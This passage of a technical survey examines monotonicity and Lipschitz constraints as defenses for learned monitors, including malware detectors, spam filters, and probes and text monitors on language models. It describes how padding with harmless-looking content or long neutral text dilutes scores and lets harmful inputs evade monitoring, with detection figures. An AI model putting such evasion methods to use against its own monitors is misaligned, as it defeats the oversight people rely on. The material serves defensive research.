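# Monotonicity and Shape Constraints as a Defense for Learned Safety Monitors

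## Learned monitors and how added content defeats them

A learned monitor is a classifier that gives each input a suspicion score and flags the input when the score reaches a threshold. A training procedure fits the scoring rule to a large collection of examples labeled "harmful" or "harmless". Such monitors filter spam, detect malware, and screen conversations with language models. Attackers try to evade all of them, and one of their oldest methods is to leave the harmful part of an input unchanged and surround it with material that looks harmless.

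Some researchers try to block this method with shape constraints, which restrict the functions the classifier can learn. The two main ones are monotonicity, which ensures that added content never lowers the score, and a Lipschitz bound, which limits how much a small change to the input can change the score.

### Two monitors and their errors

A static malware detector examines a program without running it. Software first reduces the program to a list of features, often yes/no answers to questions such as whether it imports a certain library function or asks for permission to send text messages. A classifier then turns the list into a score. *More Is Never Less* (Herzog, McFadden and Cavallaro, 2026) describes such detectors as a first line of defence, since extracting the features takes few enough resources to do at scale.

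For a language model there are two places to look. A text monitor is a second language model that reads what goes into and comes out of the first. An activation probe is a much smaller classifier that reads the first model's activations, the internal numbers which the model computes anyway as it processes each token (a word or piece of a word). A common linear probe, in the notation of Oldfield, Torr and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Linear Probes*, averages the activations over all tokens into one vector z and computes

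s = w₀ + z·w,

where w holds one learned weight for each activation and w₀ is a constant.

Newer probes are more elaborate. *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (Alfano, Stein and colleagues at Reflection AI, 2026) describes one that keeps a memory of the conversation and produces a new score at every token. With the threshold set to flag at most 5% of a set of difficult but harmless records of the model at work, the probe caught 93.1% of harmful passages, compared with 72.7% for a text monitor.

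The 93.1% is a detection rate, the share of harmful inputs that the monitor flags. The false positive rate is the share of harmless inputs that it flags. Lowering the threshold raises both, so a detection rate means little without the false positive rate. In most deployments harmless inputs far outnumber harmful ones, so designers choose thresholds that keep the false positive rate low. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) weighted a false positive on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as a missed attack when choosing thresholds for probes on Google's language model. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) describe Anthropic's system of probes and text classifiers, which flagged 0.05% of production traffic in a trial, while its predecessor had refused 0.38%.

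### What attackers want, and what it costs them

Evasion means changing a harmful input so that the monitor no longer flags it, while the input stays harmful. Incer, Theodorides and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Malware Detection Using Monotonic Classification*, built their defense on two asymmetries in evasion. First, malware authors want their programs to pass as harmless, and there is much less to gain from making a harmless program look malicious. Second, importing extra library functions that a program never calls doesn't change its behavior, but removing an import means finding another way to do what that function did.

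Some features are easy for an attacker to lower but hard to raise. For example, anyone can strip the digital signature from a program, but getting a trusted company's signature onto malware is hard. A designer can instead record the absence of a signature as the feature, so that the attacker can again only raise the value. A feature is called monotone if the attacker's permitted changes can raise it but not lower it.

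Gimenez, Sivaprasad and Fritz (2025) point out in *Certifiably robust malware detectors by design* that nobody looks at a program's bytes, so a malware author can add as much to the file as they like, provided that it still runs. By contrast, someone who alters an image to fool a classifier usually has to keep the change too small for a person to notice. Off-the-shelf tools add whole sections to a program automatically, but removing imports requires the source code, which a criminal who rents malware as a service may not have.

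An additive attack adds content and removes nothing. *Non-Negative Networks Against Adversarial Attacks* (Fleshman, Raff and colleagues, 2018) argues that attackers have little reason to try anything more difficult while additive attacks work. It cites a survey in which nine out of ten works on evading detectors of malicious PDF files used only additions. Adding content has less of an advantage over other changes in ordinary text, because a spammer, or a person typing to a language model, can reword a message far more freely than a malware author can rewrite working code.

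### Good words

The additive attack first drew close study in spam filtering. In 2005 Lowd and Meek, in *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters*, examined a trick that spammers already used, which was to pad a message with words typical of legitimate email. They trained two standard filters on 500,000 messages that Hotmail users had labelled. Both filters reduce to a list of weights and a threshold. In the simpler of the two, naive Bayes, the weight of a word is

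log [ P(word | spam) / P(word | legitimate) ],

which is negative for any word that is more common in legitimate mail than in spam. The filter adds up the weights of the words in a message, plus a constant for how common spam is overall. Every negative weight is therefore something a spammer can use. The second filter, a maximum entropy model, learns its weights differently but adds them up in the same way.

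Lowd and Meek measured how many words a spammer must add to get half of the blocked spam through, without any contact with the filter. The number depends heavily on what the spammer knows. Random dictionary words backfired because so much spam already contained them that the filters treated them as signs of spam. Words that are frequent in news articles or everyday English worked, but it usually took more than a thousand. Words that are frequent in ordinary English and rare in spam worked much better. With the best word list for each filter, 112 were enough against naive Bayes and 149 against maximum entropy.

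A spammer who could send test messages and see which ones got through did even better. One search procedure used a few thousand test messages and needed 59 added words to get past naive Bayes and 20 to get past maximum entropy. A more thorough procedure needed only 29 and 9, but it used more than 60,000 test messages. Maximum entropy was more accurate when nobody was attacking, missing 31% fewer spam messages, but it was easier to defeat by testing. It had learned some very large weights, both positive and negative.

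These are black-box attacks, in which the attacker learns about the model only by observing its outputs, if at all. In a white-box attack, the attacker knows the model completely. The US standards agency, NIST (2025), notes that this is a very strong assumption, used mainly to test a system against the worst case. An adaptive attacker knows which defense is in place and chooses an attack to suit it. A defense that claims a guarantee should be judged against this kind of attacker, because a defense that works only while it is secret fails once an attacker discovers it.

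Frequent retraining was the only remedy Lowd and Meek found effective. After they added padded spam to the training data, both filters blocked about as much spam as they had before the attack. But the experiment did not include a spammer who draws up a new word list against the retrained filter. To stop that spammer, the filter must be retrained faster than the spammer adapts, and Lowd and Meek say they hope it will be.

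Later systems had the same weakness. Herzog and colleagues describe how one team evaded the phishing detector then running in Google's Chrome browser by inserting features of harmless pages, and another lowered a PDF malware detector's scores from nearly 100% to a median of about 33% by inserting content. In both cases the evidence of harm was still in the file, but the additions outweighed it.

### A five-feature example

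An invented detector with five yes/no features illustrates the arithmetic. It adds up the weights of the features present and flags any program that scores 3 or more. The malware in the table records keystrokes and starts itself whenever the computer boots.

| Feature | Weight | Weight, negatives forbidden | Malware as written | Malware after additions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starts itself at boot | +3 | +3 | yes | yes |
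| Imports a keystroke-recording function | +2 | +2 | yes | yes |
| Has compressed code | +1 | +1 | no | no |
| Imports printing functions | −1 | 0 | no | yes |
| Contains a help file | −2 | 0 | no | yes |
| **Score with the original weights** | | | **5** | **2** |
| **Score with negatives forbidden** | | | **5** | **5** |

The original malware scores 3 + 2 = 5, so the detector flags it. Its author adds a help file, which lowers the score to 3, still just enough to be flagged. The author then imports printing functions that the program never uses, which lowers the score to 2. The detector no longer flags the malware, even though its keystroke recorder is intact.

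If negative weights are forbidden, the simplest outcome is that the two negative ones become zero and the other three stay the same, although real training would refit all five. Adding the help file or the printing functions then leaves the score unchanged, and compressing the code would raise it to 6, so no addition helps the attacker. Fleshman and colleagues ran the same comparison on real spam filters, with a white-box attacker who picked the words with the most negative weights. Adding seven words got every spam message past the ordinary filter on one collection of email, and four were enough on another. The attack failed completely against the filter without negative weights, though that filter was less accurate on ordinary mail.

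The example also shows where that loss comes from. Take a legitimate printer utility that starts at boot, has compressed code, imports printing functions and contains a help file. The original detector gives it 3 + 1 − 1 − 2 = 1 and lets it pass. Without negative weights, it scores 4 and is wrongly flagged. Raising the threshold to 5 clears the utility and still catches the keystroke recorder, but it misses malware whose only scored features are starting at boot and having compressed code. That malware scores 4, and the original detector caught it. No choice of non-negative weights can catch this malware and clear the utility, because the utility has every feature of the malware plus two more, so its score must be at least as high.

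### Dilution by averaging

Averaging can also let added content defeat a monitor, even without negative weights. Suppose a probe on a language model averages its scores over all tokens, and its threshold is 1. A harmful request of 50 tokens, each scoring 4, has an average of 4. Surrounding it with 950 tokens of neutral text, each scoring exactly 0, lowers the average to 0.2, which is below the threshold. The added tokens lower the average by increasing the token count, even though none of them counts as evidence of harmlessness.

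Kramár and colleagues saw this happen on a large scale. Their linear probe with averaging, trained only on short inputs, missed 13.69% of short cyberattack requests and 99.13% of those within very long stretches of harmless code. A more flexible probe that was also trained on long inputs missed 1.34%, but took 22 times the resources to train. Using the highest-scoring tokens instead of the average also removes most of the dilution, but several such probes raised many more false alarms on long harmless inputs.

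Text monitors have a similar problem, although they contain no explicit average over scores. In *LongGuard*, Chen, Wu and Hu (2026) placed harmful passages inside neutral Wikipedia text and tested 15 configurations of language-model monitors. As the total length grew from roughly 250 words to 32,000, the detection rate fell by about 50 percentage points on average. When they filled the same space with copies of the harmful passage instead, the rate fell by only about 18 points, so most of the original drop came from the shrinking share of harmful text. Chen and colleagues did not choose the filler to fool the monitors, so an attacker who did might well reduce detection further.

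### The two constraints

For two inputs, write x ≤ x′ when every feature of x′ is at least as large as the same feature of x. A classifier f is monotone if

x ≤ x′ implies f(x) ≤ f(x′).

Intuitively, nothing an attacker adds can lower a monotonic monitor's score, so a flagged input stays flagged. Gimenez and colleagues prove this formally. The guarantee requires that added content never lower the value of any feature. In the averaging probe, added text lowers the average, so the condition x ≤ x′ fails before the classifier is applied.

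The Lipschitz constant of a classifier is the largest ratio of change in score to size of change in input:

L = max |f(x) − f(x′)| / ‖x − x′‖, over all pairs of different inputs.

A Lipschitz constraint limits how steeply the score can change, so an input well above the threshold needs a large change to fall below it. If the size of a change is the number of features changed, the five-feature detector has a Lipschitz constant of L = 3, its largest weight, and forbidding negative weights does not change L. With L = 0.5, an attacker would need at least five changes to bring a score of 5 below 3. Given L and the score's distance from the threshold, one can calculate a certified radius, a size of change below which the decision provably cannot flip.

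Monotonicity protects a monitor against additions of any size, but not against an attacker who removes or rewords the incriminating part. A Lipschitz bound covers both additions and removals, but only small ones, and a malware author can easily append megabytes of filler. For each constraint, the questions to settle are exactly what it guarantees, against which attackers, and how much performance the monitor loses when nobody is attacking, which Incer and colleagues call the "cost of security".

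## What monotonicity guarantees and what it gives up

Because attackers edit programs and the condition x ≤ x′ compares lists of features, Gimenez and colleagues first relate programs to one another through the attacker's edits. M is the set of transformations the attacker can make, such as adding a section to a file or importing another function. P ≼ P′ means that some sequence of transformations in M turns program P into program P′.

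Doing nothing turns any program into itself, so P ≼ P. An attacker who can get from P to P′ and from P′ to P″ can also get from P to P″ in two steps. A relation with these two properties is called a preorder. The relation ≼ leaves many pairs of programs unranked. For example, additions can't turn a text editor into a calculator, or the reverse.

A feature mapping φ turns each program into a list of numbers, and a classifier f turns the list into a score. With threshold τ, the detector is robust if

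P ≼ P′ and f(φ(P)) ≥ τ together imply f(φ(P′)) ≥ τ.

In other words, no sequence of available transformations turns a detection into a miss.

### Proposition 1

Gimenez and colleagues' first proposition has two conditions. The feature mapping must respect the attacker's order, so that P ≼ P′ implies φ(P) ≤ φ(P′), and the classifier must be monotone. The detector is then robust. They call this "straightforward", and the proof is short:

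1. Suppose the detector flags P, and the attacker turns P into P′.
2. The mapping respects the attacker's order, so no feature has fallen: φ(P) ≤ φ(P′).
3. The classifier is monotone, so the score hasn't fallen either: f(φ(P)) ≤ f(φ(P′)).
4. The score of P was at least τ, so the score of P′ is too.

This proof doesn't depend on the number or size of the transformations, or on how the attacker chose them. It holds even if the attacker knows every weight in the model and has unlimited computing power. It also holds however well or badly the model was trained. A detector that flags nothing is robust under this definition because it has no detections to lose, so robustness has to be weighed together with the detection rate and the false positive rate.

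In practice, the condition on the feature mapping is easier to violate. EMBER, a widely used set of several thousand features for Windows programs, includes each character's share of a program's readable text. Removing text from a program is hard, but an attacker can easily lower a character's share by adding text made of other characters. A plain count would avoid this problem, because adding text can't lower it.

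Incer and colleagues checked this condition feature by feature. They kept yes/no features that an attacker can't easily change, or can easily change in only one direction. They dropped features that an attacker can easily change in both directions, such as the network addresses a program contacts, since the attacker can use a different server. These human judgments about what is easy can go out of date, so Gimenez and colleagues make their certificate conditional on someone updating the analysis as attackers learn new tricks.

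### Guarantees that run out

Most other certified defenses cover only input changes up to a certain size. Many use randomized smoothing, in which a detector classifies many randomly altered copies of an input and returns the most common label. A small change to the input has little effect on the mix of altered copies, so it can't overturn a large majority.

In *RS-Del*, Huang, Marchant and colleagues (2023) delete bytes from the copies at random. In the setting they favor, each copy loses 99.5% of its bytes on average. On one collection of Windows programs, this gave a median certified radius of 137 bytes, or about 0.06% of the file, and accuracy fell from 98.9% to 96.5%. Adjusting the voting threshold to favor malware raised the median radius for malware to as much as 582 bytes at the same accuracy. On a second collection, accuracy fell much further, from 98.9% to 86.9%, for a radius of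 68 bytes.

Even a small radius can be useful. Huang and colleagues found that 83% of the matches made by one set of hand-written malware rules depended on fewer than 128 bytes, so edits of that size could evade most of those rules. Unlike monotonicity, their guarantee also covers deletions and replacements. But appending a megabyte to a malware file is far outside the radius it covers.

A different voting scheme shows exactly where such a guarantee ends. *Certified Adversarial Robustness of Machine Learning-based Malware Detectors via (De)Randomized Smoothing* (2024) describes a detector that cuts a file into chunks of z bytes, classifies each chunk and goes with the majority. Appending p bytes affects at most Δ = ⌈p/z⌉ + 1 chunks, where ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up. The file therefore stays flagged if its malicious-looking chunks outnumber the others by at least Δ. The certified accuracy is the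 share of files that the detector classifies correctly and for which this margin is large enough. For one version with 512-byte chunks, it changed with the amount of inserted content as follows:

| Inserted content, as a share of the original file | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|
| 1% | 95.8% |
| 50% | 85.6% |
| 90% | 43.1% |
| 100% | 0% |

An attacker who doubles the file's length can add as many harmless-looking chunks as the file originally had. This is the same dilution problem, but with votes instead of averages.

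*Towards Certified Malware Detection* (Giri, Nicolazzo and colleagues, 2026) certifies the detector against changes to the feature list instead of the bytes. In its worked example, the detector flags 90 of 100 noisy copies, which gives a radius of 0.23. If one of the features is an unscaled count of imported functions, adding a single import changes it by 1, which is outside that radius. Even 0.23 may be too large, because the formula for the radius comes from a theorem about random noise on every feature, and this detector adds noise to only a tenth of the features it keeps in each copy.

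### Is every robust detector monotone?

Gimenez and colleagues also give a converse. By their Proposition 2, for any robust detector there are functions g and h such that

f∘φ = (f∘h)∘(g∘φ), and f∘h is monotone.

The function g re-maps the features, and f∘h (f applied after h) is a monotone classifier that works on the re-mapped features. Herzog and colleagues conclude from the two propositions together that monotonicity is sufficient and necessary for robustness to additive attacks.

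Gimenez and colleagues give an example of a useful re-mapping. Suppose an attacker can replace calls to the function CreateFile with calls to an equivalent, CreateFileEx. Each swap lowers the CreateFile count, so a monotone classifier that uses this count loses its guarantee. If the re-mapping g adds the two counts together, a swap leaves the sum unchanged and extra calls can only raise it.

The general proof starts with any function g that gives higher values to feature lists with higher scores under f, and equal values to lists with equal scores. For each value of g, h returns one list that has that value. Then h(g(v)) may be a different list from v, but it has the same score, so f(h(g(v))) = f(v). A larger value of g always corresponds to a higher score, so f∘h is monotone.

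But g can simply be f, in which case the only re-mapped feature is the old detector's score, and the monotone classifier passes it through unchanged. This choice satisfies the proposition but doesn't help build a robust detector, because finding g requires already having the detector. With g = f, both claims also hold for detectors that aren't robust, such as the five-feature detector, which a help file and some unused printing functions defeat.

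The proof by Gimenez and colleagues uses robustness only once, to conclude that P ≼ P′ implies f(φ(P)) ≤ f(φ(P′)). This doesn't follow from their definition of robustness, which concerns only the decision at the threshold. Suppose the threshold is 3 and a detector gives some malware a score of 5. The attacker can lower the score to 4 by adding a help file, but can't lower it any further. The detector flags the malware either way, so it satisfies the definition even though the score has fallen. Without the inequality, the proof doesn't establish that the re-mapped features respect the attacker's order, which Proposition 1 requires, or that the decomposition is meaningful.

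Applying the argument to the decision instead of the score repairs this. Let d(P) = 1 if the detector flags P and 0 if it doesn't. Robustness then means exactly that

P ≼ P′ implies d(P) ≤ d(P′),

because the only way to violate the inequality is for a flagged P to become an unflagged P′. If g outputs this decision as a single feature with the value 0 or 1, both conditions of Proposition 1 hold. So the converse is correct for yes/no decisions: a detector is robust exactly when its decision is monotone in the attacker's order. It does not follow that the score is monotone, or that the decision is monotone in the original features.

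The difference between scores and decisions matters when someone changes the threshold. In the example with scores of 5 and 4, raising the threshold from 3 to 4.5 makes adding the help file a successful attack. A detector is robust at every threshold only if additions never lower its score, since otherwise some threshold lies between the score before and the score after. Herzog and colleagues make the same distinction and give their detector the stronger property.

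Even after the repair, Proposition 2 only shows that a suitable g exists. Gimenez and colleagues try to learn one from examples of attacks with their system, ERDALT, and they describe the result as empirically rather than certifiably robust.

### Why no detector does better against unlimited additions

Against an attacker who can add anything, a detector that isn't robust to added content can't end up with more detections than the best robust one, however many more it starts with.

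Take any detector f, and let the attacker replace a feature list x with any x′ ≥ x. The worst score the attacker can reach, or get arbitrarily close to, is

f↓(x) = inf { f(x′) : x′ ≥ x },

where inf, the infimum, is the minimum or the limit that the scores approach. This worst-case score has two useful properties:

- **It never exceeds f(x)**, because the attacker can always leave the input alone.
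- **It is monotone.** Suppose x ≤ y. An attacker who starts from x can first turn x into y and then do anything that was possible from y. Starting from x therefore gives at least as many options, so f↓(x) ≤ f↓(y).

The function f↓ can itself serve as a detector with the same threshold τ. Under attack, f catches a harmful input x only if every x′ ≥ x scores at least τ, which is the same as f↓(x) ≥ τ. Additions can't lower f↓, so the two detectors catch the same attacked inputs. Nobody alters the harmless inputs, and f↓ never scores them higher than f does, so its false positive rate is the same or lower. Since f↓ is monotone, no detector does better under attack than the best monotone one at the same false positive rate.

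For the five-feature detector, f↓ scores every program as if it already had a help file and printing functions, so the score is the sum of the program's positive weights minus 3. The keystroke recorder scores 2 and the legitimate printer utility scores 1. With a threshold of 2, both f and f↓ flag the recorder even after the attack, and neither flags the utility. But f also flags a harmless program whose only scored feature is that it starts at boot. That program scores 3 under f and 0 under f↓.

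Krishnaswamy, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Classification with Strategically Withheld Data*, prove a yes/no version of this result for college admissions. Their applicants remove features instead of adding them, by withholding test scores that would hurt them. For any admission rule, another rule gives every applicant the same outcome and no reason to withhold anything. Economists call this the revelation principle. The outcomes match exactly because all applicants, good and bad, report whatever suits them best. With a monitor, only the harmful inputs change, so the false positive rate can fall.

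### Weaker attackers and rare attacks

The argument assumes an attacker who knows the detector completely, can add without limit, and can do nothing else.

The step in which the attacker first turns x into y and then makes more additions fails when additions are limited, because someone who can make five additions may not be able to make five more. Suppose malware comes with no documentation files, harmless programs that are otherwise identical come with ten, and the attacker can add at most five. A detector that flags programs with fewer than six such files makes no mistakes. No monotone detector can match it, because one that flags the malware must also flag the harmless programs. Krishnaswamy and colleagues give an abstract counterexample of the same kind.

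An attacker who doesn't know how the detector works is also weaker. For instance, when Lowd and Meek added random dictionary words to spam, the words made it look more like spam. Against such an attacker, a detector that isn't monotone can catch much more than f↓ would suggest.

Some feature lists may also be out of reach because no working program has them. Herzog and colleagues treat attacks that edit the feature list directly as an upper bound on what an attacker can do, because code copied from a harmless app brings other features with it. If every way of adding some harmless feature also added a suspicious one that counted equally against the program, the detector could safely count the harmless feature in the program's favor. Its decisions would still be monotone in the attacker's order on programs, although not in each feature separately.

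If the attacker can also remove or reword content, the same reasoning applies with a different order on inputs. A classifier that is monotone only under additions is no longer guaranteed to be among the best. In the extreme case, an attacker can give any harmful input the same features as a harmless one, and no classifier that uses only those features can tell them apart.

Even when attackers have all the powers the argument assumes, they may not use them often. Suppose two detectors have the same false positive rate. The unconstrained one catches 90% of harmful inputs that nobody has padded and 10% of those that somebody has. The monotone one catches 75% of both. If a share q of harmful inputs is padded, the unconstrained detector catches

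0.90(1 − q) + 0.10q = 0.90 − 0.80q

of the total. This is more than 0.75 as long as q is below about 19%. These numbers are invented, but the calculation applies to any pair of detectors. Its weak point is that q depends on the choice of detector. Once attackers find out that padding works, more of them will probably use it, so a low q in past data is poor evidence that q will stay low.

### What a monotone classifier cannot express

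The rule "flag a program that records keystrokes, unless it has a settings window" could work well when nobody is attacking, if legitimate keyboard tools usually have such a window and spyware usually doesn't. But no monotone classifier can express this rule, because adding the window changes the decision from "flag" to "pass". An attacker could defeat the rule by adding a window that never opens, so its worst-case version f↓ never flags anything. With only these two features, a monotone classifier must either flag all keystroke recorders, including legitimate ones, or pass those without a settings window.

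Every monotone yes/no rule amounts to a list of incriminating combinations of features. It flags an input if the input has all the features in at least one combination, whatever else the input contains. Few of the possible rules have this form. With n yes/no features there are 2ⁿ different inputs, and a rule can flag or pass each one, which makes 2 to the power 2ⁿ rules in total:

| Yes/no features | All rules | Monotone rules | Monotone share |
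|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 16 | 6 | 37.5% |
| 3 | 256 | 20 | 7.8% |
| 4 | 65,536 | 168 | 0.26% |
| 5 | 4,294,967,296 | 7,581 | 0.0002% |

The shares overstate the loss, because most of the 65,536 rules on four features are arbitrary patterns that nobody would want in a detector. Many sensible rules are monotone, such as "at least two of these four" or "A together with either B or C". The practical loss depends on how much an unconstrained detector gains from rules with an "unless" in them.

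The loss is greatest for harmless programs with many features. A large office program may import nearly every common function, and so contain all the features of some small piece of malware, as the printer utility did. Herzog and colleagues describe an extreme case in which malware differs from harmless programs only in lacking signs of harmlessness. A monotone detector can't flag any of that malware without also flagging harmless programs.

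*Monotone Classification with Relative Approximations* (2025) defines the optimal monotone error of a set of labeled examples as the smallest number of mistakes that any monotone classifier makes on it. Once all the labels are known, a computer can find a classifier that achieves this minimum, and the time required grows polynomially rather than exponentially with the size of the set.

A harmful input x and a harmless input y conflict if y ≥ x, because a monotone classifier must get at least one of them wrong. If no two conflicting pairs share an input, each pair forces a separate mistake. By a standard theorem about matchings, the optimal monotone error is the largest number of conflicting pairs that can be chosen without using any input twice. Suppose two pieces of malware start at boot and have compressed code, and five legitimate utilities do the same and also contain a help file. All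 ten pairs conflict, but at most two can be chosen without reusing a piece of malware, so the optimal monotone error is 2. The best monotone classifier misses both pieces of malware instead of flagging all five utilities.

A designer could use this calculation to compare feature sets before training, but a low number doesn't prove that the loss will be small. With thousands of features, few inputs in a sample contain all the features of another, so few pairs conflict. The classifier with the fewest mistakes on the sample may still do badly on new inputs. Krishnaswamy and colleagues warn that their own version of the calculation can produce complicated rules that don't carry over to new data when there are many features.

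A monotone classifier can still use evidence of harmlessness that attackers can't easily fake, such as a trusted company's signature, as long as the feature records the absence of that evidence. It must ignore evidence of harmlessness that anyone can add, such as a help file.

A detector doesn't have to give up all such evidence. *Learning Security Classifiers with Verified Global Robustness Properties* (2021) points out that many features that attackers can easily change still improve accuracy when nobody is attacking. One property it proposes lets a detector use these features, provided that changing such a feature never clears an input that the detector flagged with high confidence, for example above 0.98. Harmless-looking content can still clear a borderline program, which reduces false positives, but it can also clear malware that the detector flagged with less confidence.

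## How monotone classifiers are built, and designs that fall short

A detector with 1,000 yes/no features has 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible inputs, too many to test one by one for monotonicity. Ordinary training doesn't make a classifier monotone, because it learns any pattern that reduces errors, including harmless-looking features that lower the score. Designers therefore either build the classifier so that it must be monotone, or train it without that constraint and then prove that it is.

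### Non-negative weights

A neural network passes its input through a series of layers. Each layer turns a list of numbers h into a new list

σ(Wh + b),

where W is a table of learned weights, b is a list of learned constants called biases, and σ is a fixed function, the activation, which acts on each number separately. A common activation is ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero: ReLU(z) = max(0, z).

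If no weight is negative and the activation never decreases, the whole network is monotone. Cooper, Nadali and colleagues (2026), in *Monotonicity as an Architectural Bias for Robust Language Models*, give the short standard proof:

1. Suppose h ≤ h′, so that no number falls in going from h to h′.
2. Every number in Wh is a sum of entries of h multiplied by weights of zero or more, so Wh ≤ Wh′.
3. Adding b to both sides preserves the inequality, and so does applying σ. The layer's output therefore hasn't fallen.
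4. The next layer receives a list in which nothing has fallen, so the same argument applies to it, and so on up to the score.

The biases can have either sign. Fleshman and colleagues point out that a one-layer detector that flags scores of zero or more needs a negative bias, because it would otherwise flag every program. Harmless-looking features still help set this bias during training, but they don't lower any particular program's score.

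An ordinary training step can make a weight negative, so the designer has to prevent this. Fleshman and colleagues use clipping, which sets every negative weight to zero after each step. Cooper and colleagues instead train an unrestricted number v and use w = log(1 + eᵛ) as the weight. This function, called softplus, is always positive. For example, v = −3 gives a weight of about 0.05, and v = 3 gives about 3.05. Because a softplus weight can't be exactly zero, as a clipped weight can, a help file would always count very slightly as evidence of harm.

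### The convexity limit

A network with non-negative weights and ReLU activations can represent only convex functions, as Sartor, Sinigaglia and Susto explain in *Advancing Constrained Monotonic Neural Networks* (2025). For a convex function, the score at the midpoint of two inputs is never higher than the average of their scores. As a feature rises, the score can climb faster and faster but can't level off.

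*Constrained Monotonic Neural Networks* (Runje and Shankaranarayana, 2022) illustrates this with the curve x³ between −1 and 1, which rises steeply, flattens around zero and then steepens again. A ReLU network with non-negative weights could follow the right half of the curve but not the left half. Increasing the hidden units from 2 to 32 made little difference.

The same limit can affect a detector that uses counts. Suppose it should flag programs that import at least five networking functions and at least five encryption functions. This rule is monotone, but no non-negative ReLU network can express it. A program with ten networking functions and no encryption functions should pass, and so should one with the reverse. The midpoint of these two inputs has five of each, so it should be flagged. But the network's score there can't exceed the average of the two passing scores, so the midpoint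 passes too.

With yes/no features this problem disappears, because no list of yes/no answers lies between others. Take the rule "(a and b) or (c and d)", where each letter is 1 if the program has that feature and 0 if it doesn't. Two ReLU units are enough:

s = ReLU(a + b − 1) + ReLU(c + d − 1).

| Features present | First unit | Second unit | s |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| a, c | 0 | 0 | 0 |
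| a, b | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| a, b, c | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| a, b, c, d | 1 | 1 | 2 |

The detector flags a program when s is at least 1. Every monotone yes/no rule can be written as a list of feature combinations that are each enough to trigger a flag, so the same construction works for all of them. Each combination of k features gets one unit, which adds up those features and subtracts k − 1, so a long list needs many units.

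Convexity still restricts the scores. If two features each add 1 to the score, together they must add at least 2. When both are signs of the same behavior, the score can overstate the evidence, even if the decision is right.

For continuous inputs, the older solution is an S-shaped activation such as the sigmoid, which levels off at both ends. Networks with non-negative weights and this activation can approximate any continuous monotone function over a bounded range of inputs, given enough layers (universal approximation). Cooper and colleagues attribute this property to non-negative networks in general, but it doesn't hold with ReLU. Sigmoid networks are harder to train because changing the weights has almost no effect on the output where the curve is flat.

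Runje and Shankaranarayana keep ReLU and add two activations derived from it. Some units in each layer use ReLU, others use its mirror image min(0, z), and the rest use a function that rises from −1 to 1 and is flat on either side. They prove universal approximation with at most as many layers as there are input features. Sartor and colleagues show that four layers are enough for any number of features, and that the third activation is unnecessary. Alternating ReLU with its mirror image already produces a step:

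ReLU(min(0, αx − 0.5) + 1).

This function equals 0 when αx is below −0.5 and 1 when αx is above 0.5, so a large α makes it almost a jump. A network can approximate any monotone function by combining such jumps.

Sartor and colleagues also found a way to drop the restriction on the weights. Their layer computes

W⁺σ(x) + W⁻σ(−x) + b,

where W⁺ contains the positive weights and W⁻ the negative ones. When x rises, σ(−x) falls or stays the same, and multiplying by a negative weight turns a fall into a rise. On five ordinary prediction tasks, this design did at least as well as other monotone models. The gains over plain non-negative sigmoid networks ranged from 69.3% to 69.5% accuracy on COMPAS, a data set about whether criminal defendants reoffend, to 89% to 94% on heart disease. Only a few features in each task had to be monotone, so these results say little about a malware detector in which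 every feature must be.

### Boosted trees

A boosted-tree classifier adds up the outputs of many small decision trees. Each tree sorts programs by one feature after another until they reach an end point, or leaf, which holds a number. Incer and colleagues used boosted trees for their monotone malware detector. XGBoost, a widely used software library, can enforce monotonicity while it grows each tree:

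1. When it considers splitting programs on a feature, it calculates one value for the low side and one for the high side. It rejects the split if the high side would get the lower value.
2. It takes the midpoint of the two values. All later values on the low side must stay at or below this midpoint, and all later values on the high side must stay at or above it.
3. Splits further down inherit these limits and can add tighter ones. A value outside its limits moves to the nearest permitted value.

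Suppose the first split is on whether a program starts itself at boot, with a value of 1 if it doesn't and 3 if it does. Without limits, later splits could give 2.8 to programs that record keystrokes but don't start at boot, and 1.5 to programs that start at boot and have no compressed code. The author of an uncompressed keystroke recorder could then lower its score from 2.8 to 1.5 by making it start at boot. If the midpoint, 2, is used as a limit, the score is at most 2 before this change and at least 2 after it.

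The general proof follows the same reasoning. When features rise, a program either stays in the same leaf or crosses from the low side to the high side at some split. If it crosses, the midpoint of that split lies between the old value and the new one. Each tree is therefore monotone, and so is their sum.

Trees jump from one value to another, so they aren't limited to convex functions, and a sum of enough monotone trees can express any monotone yes/no rule. However, XGBoost limits the values in each tree more strictly than monotonicity requires. Suppose the score should be 1 when a program has feature a or feature b, and half of all programs have b. Splitting on a gives 0.5 for programs without it and 1 for programs with it. XGBoost then caps the value for programs without a at the midpoint, 0.75, so a program with only b can't get more than that from this tree, even though 1 would still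 be monotone. Later trees can make up the difference.

### Minimums, maximums and lattices

In *Monotonic Networks* (1997), Sill built a network from groups of linear functions with positive weights. The network takes the highest value in each group, then outputs the lowest of these. Both steps preserve monotonicity, so raising an input never lowers the output. To keep the weights positive, Sill wrote each one as eᶻ and trained z without constraints.

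In this form, "(a and b) or (c and d)" becomes

min( max(a, c), max(a, d), max(b, c), max(b, d) ).

The maximums can form the convex parts of a function, and the minimum can form the parts that level off. Sill proves that such networks can approximate any continuous monotone function with bounded slopes.

Sill tested the design by predicting the ratings of 196 corporate bonds from ten financial ratios. The best monotone network had an average test error of 3.43, compared with 3.77 for the best ordinary neural network and 4.09 for a linear model. The monotone networks fitted the training data less closely but did better on new bonds. A stronger company should generally have a higher rating, so the constraint mostly prevented the network from learning noise. Malware detection suits the constraint less well, because signs that a program is harmless are often real evidence when nobody is attacking.

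Min-max networks are hard to train because a single linear function determines the output for each training example, and only that function is corrected. *Smooth Min-Max Monotonic Networks* (2024) reports that training often gets stuck for this reason, and replaces the minimum and maximum with smooth approximations so that each example corrects every function at least slightly.

A calibrated lattice is a lookup table with interpolation. First, a rising curve rescales each feature to lie between 0 and 1. The lattice then stores one value for every combination of extremes. For two rescaled features a and b, the score is

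(1 − a)(1 − b)θ₀₀ + a(1 − b)θ₁₀ + (1 − a)bθ₀₁ + abθ₁₁.

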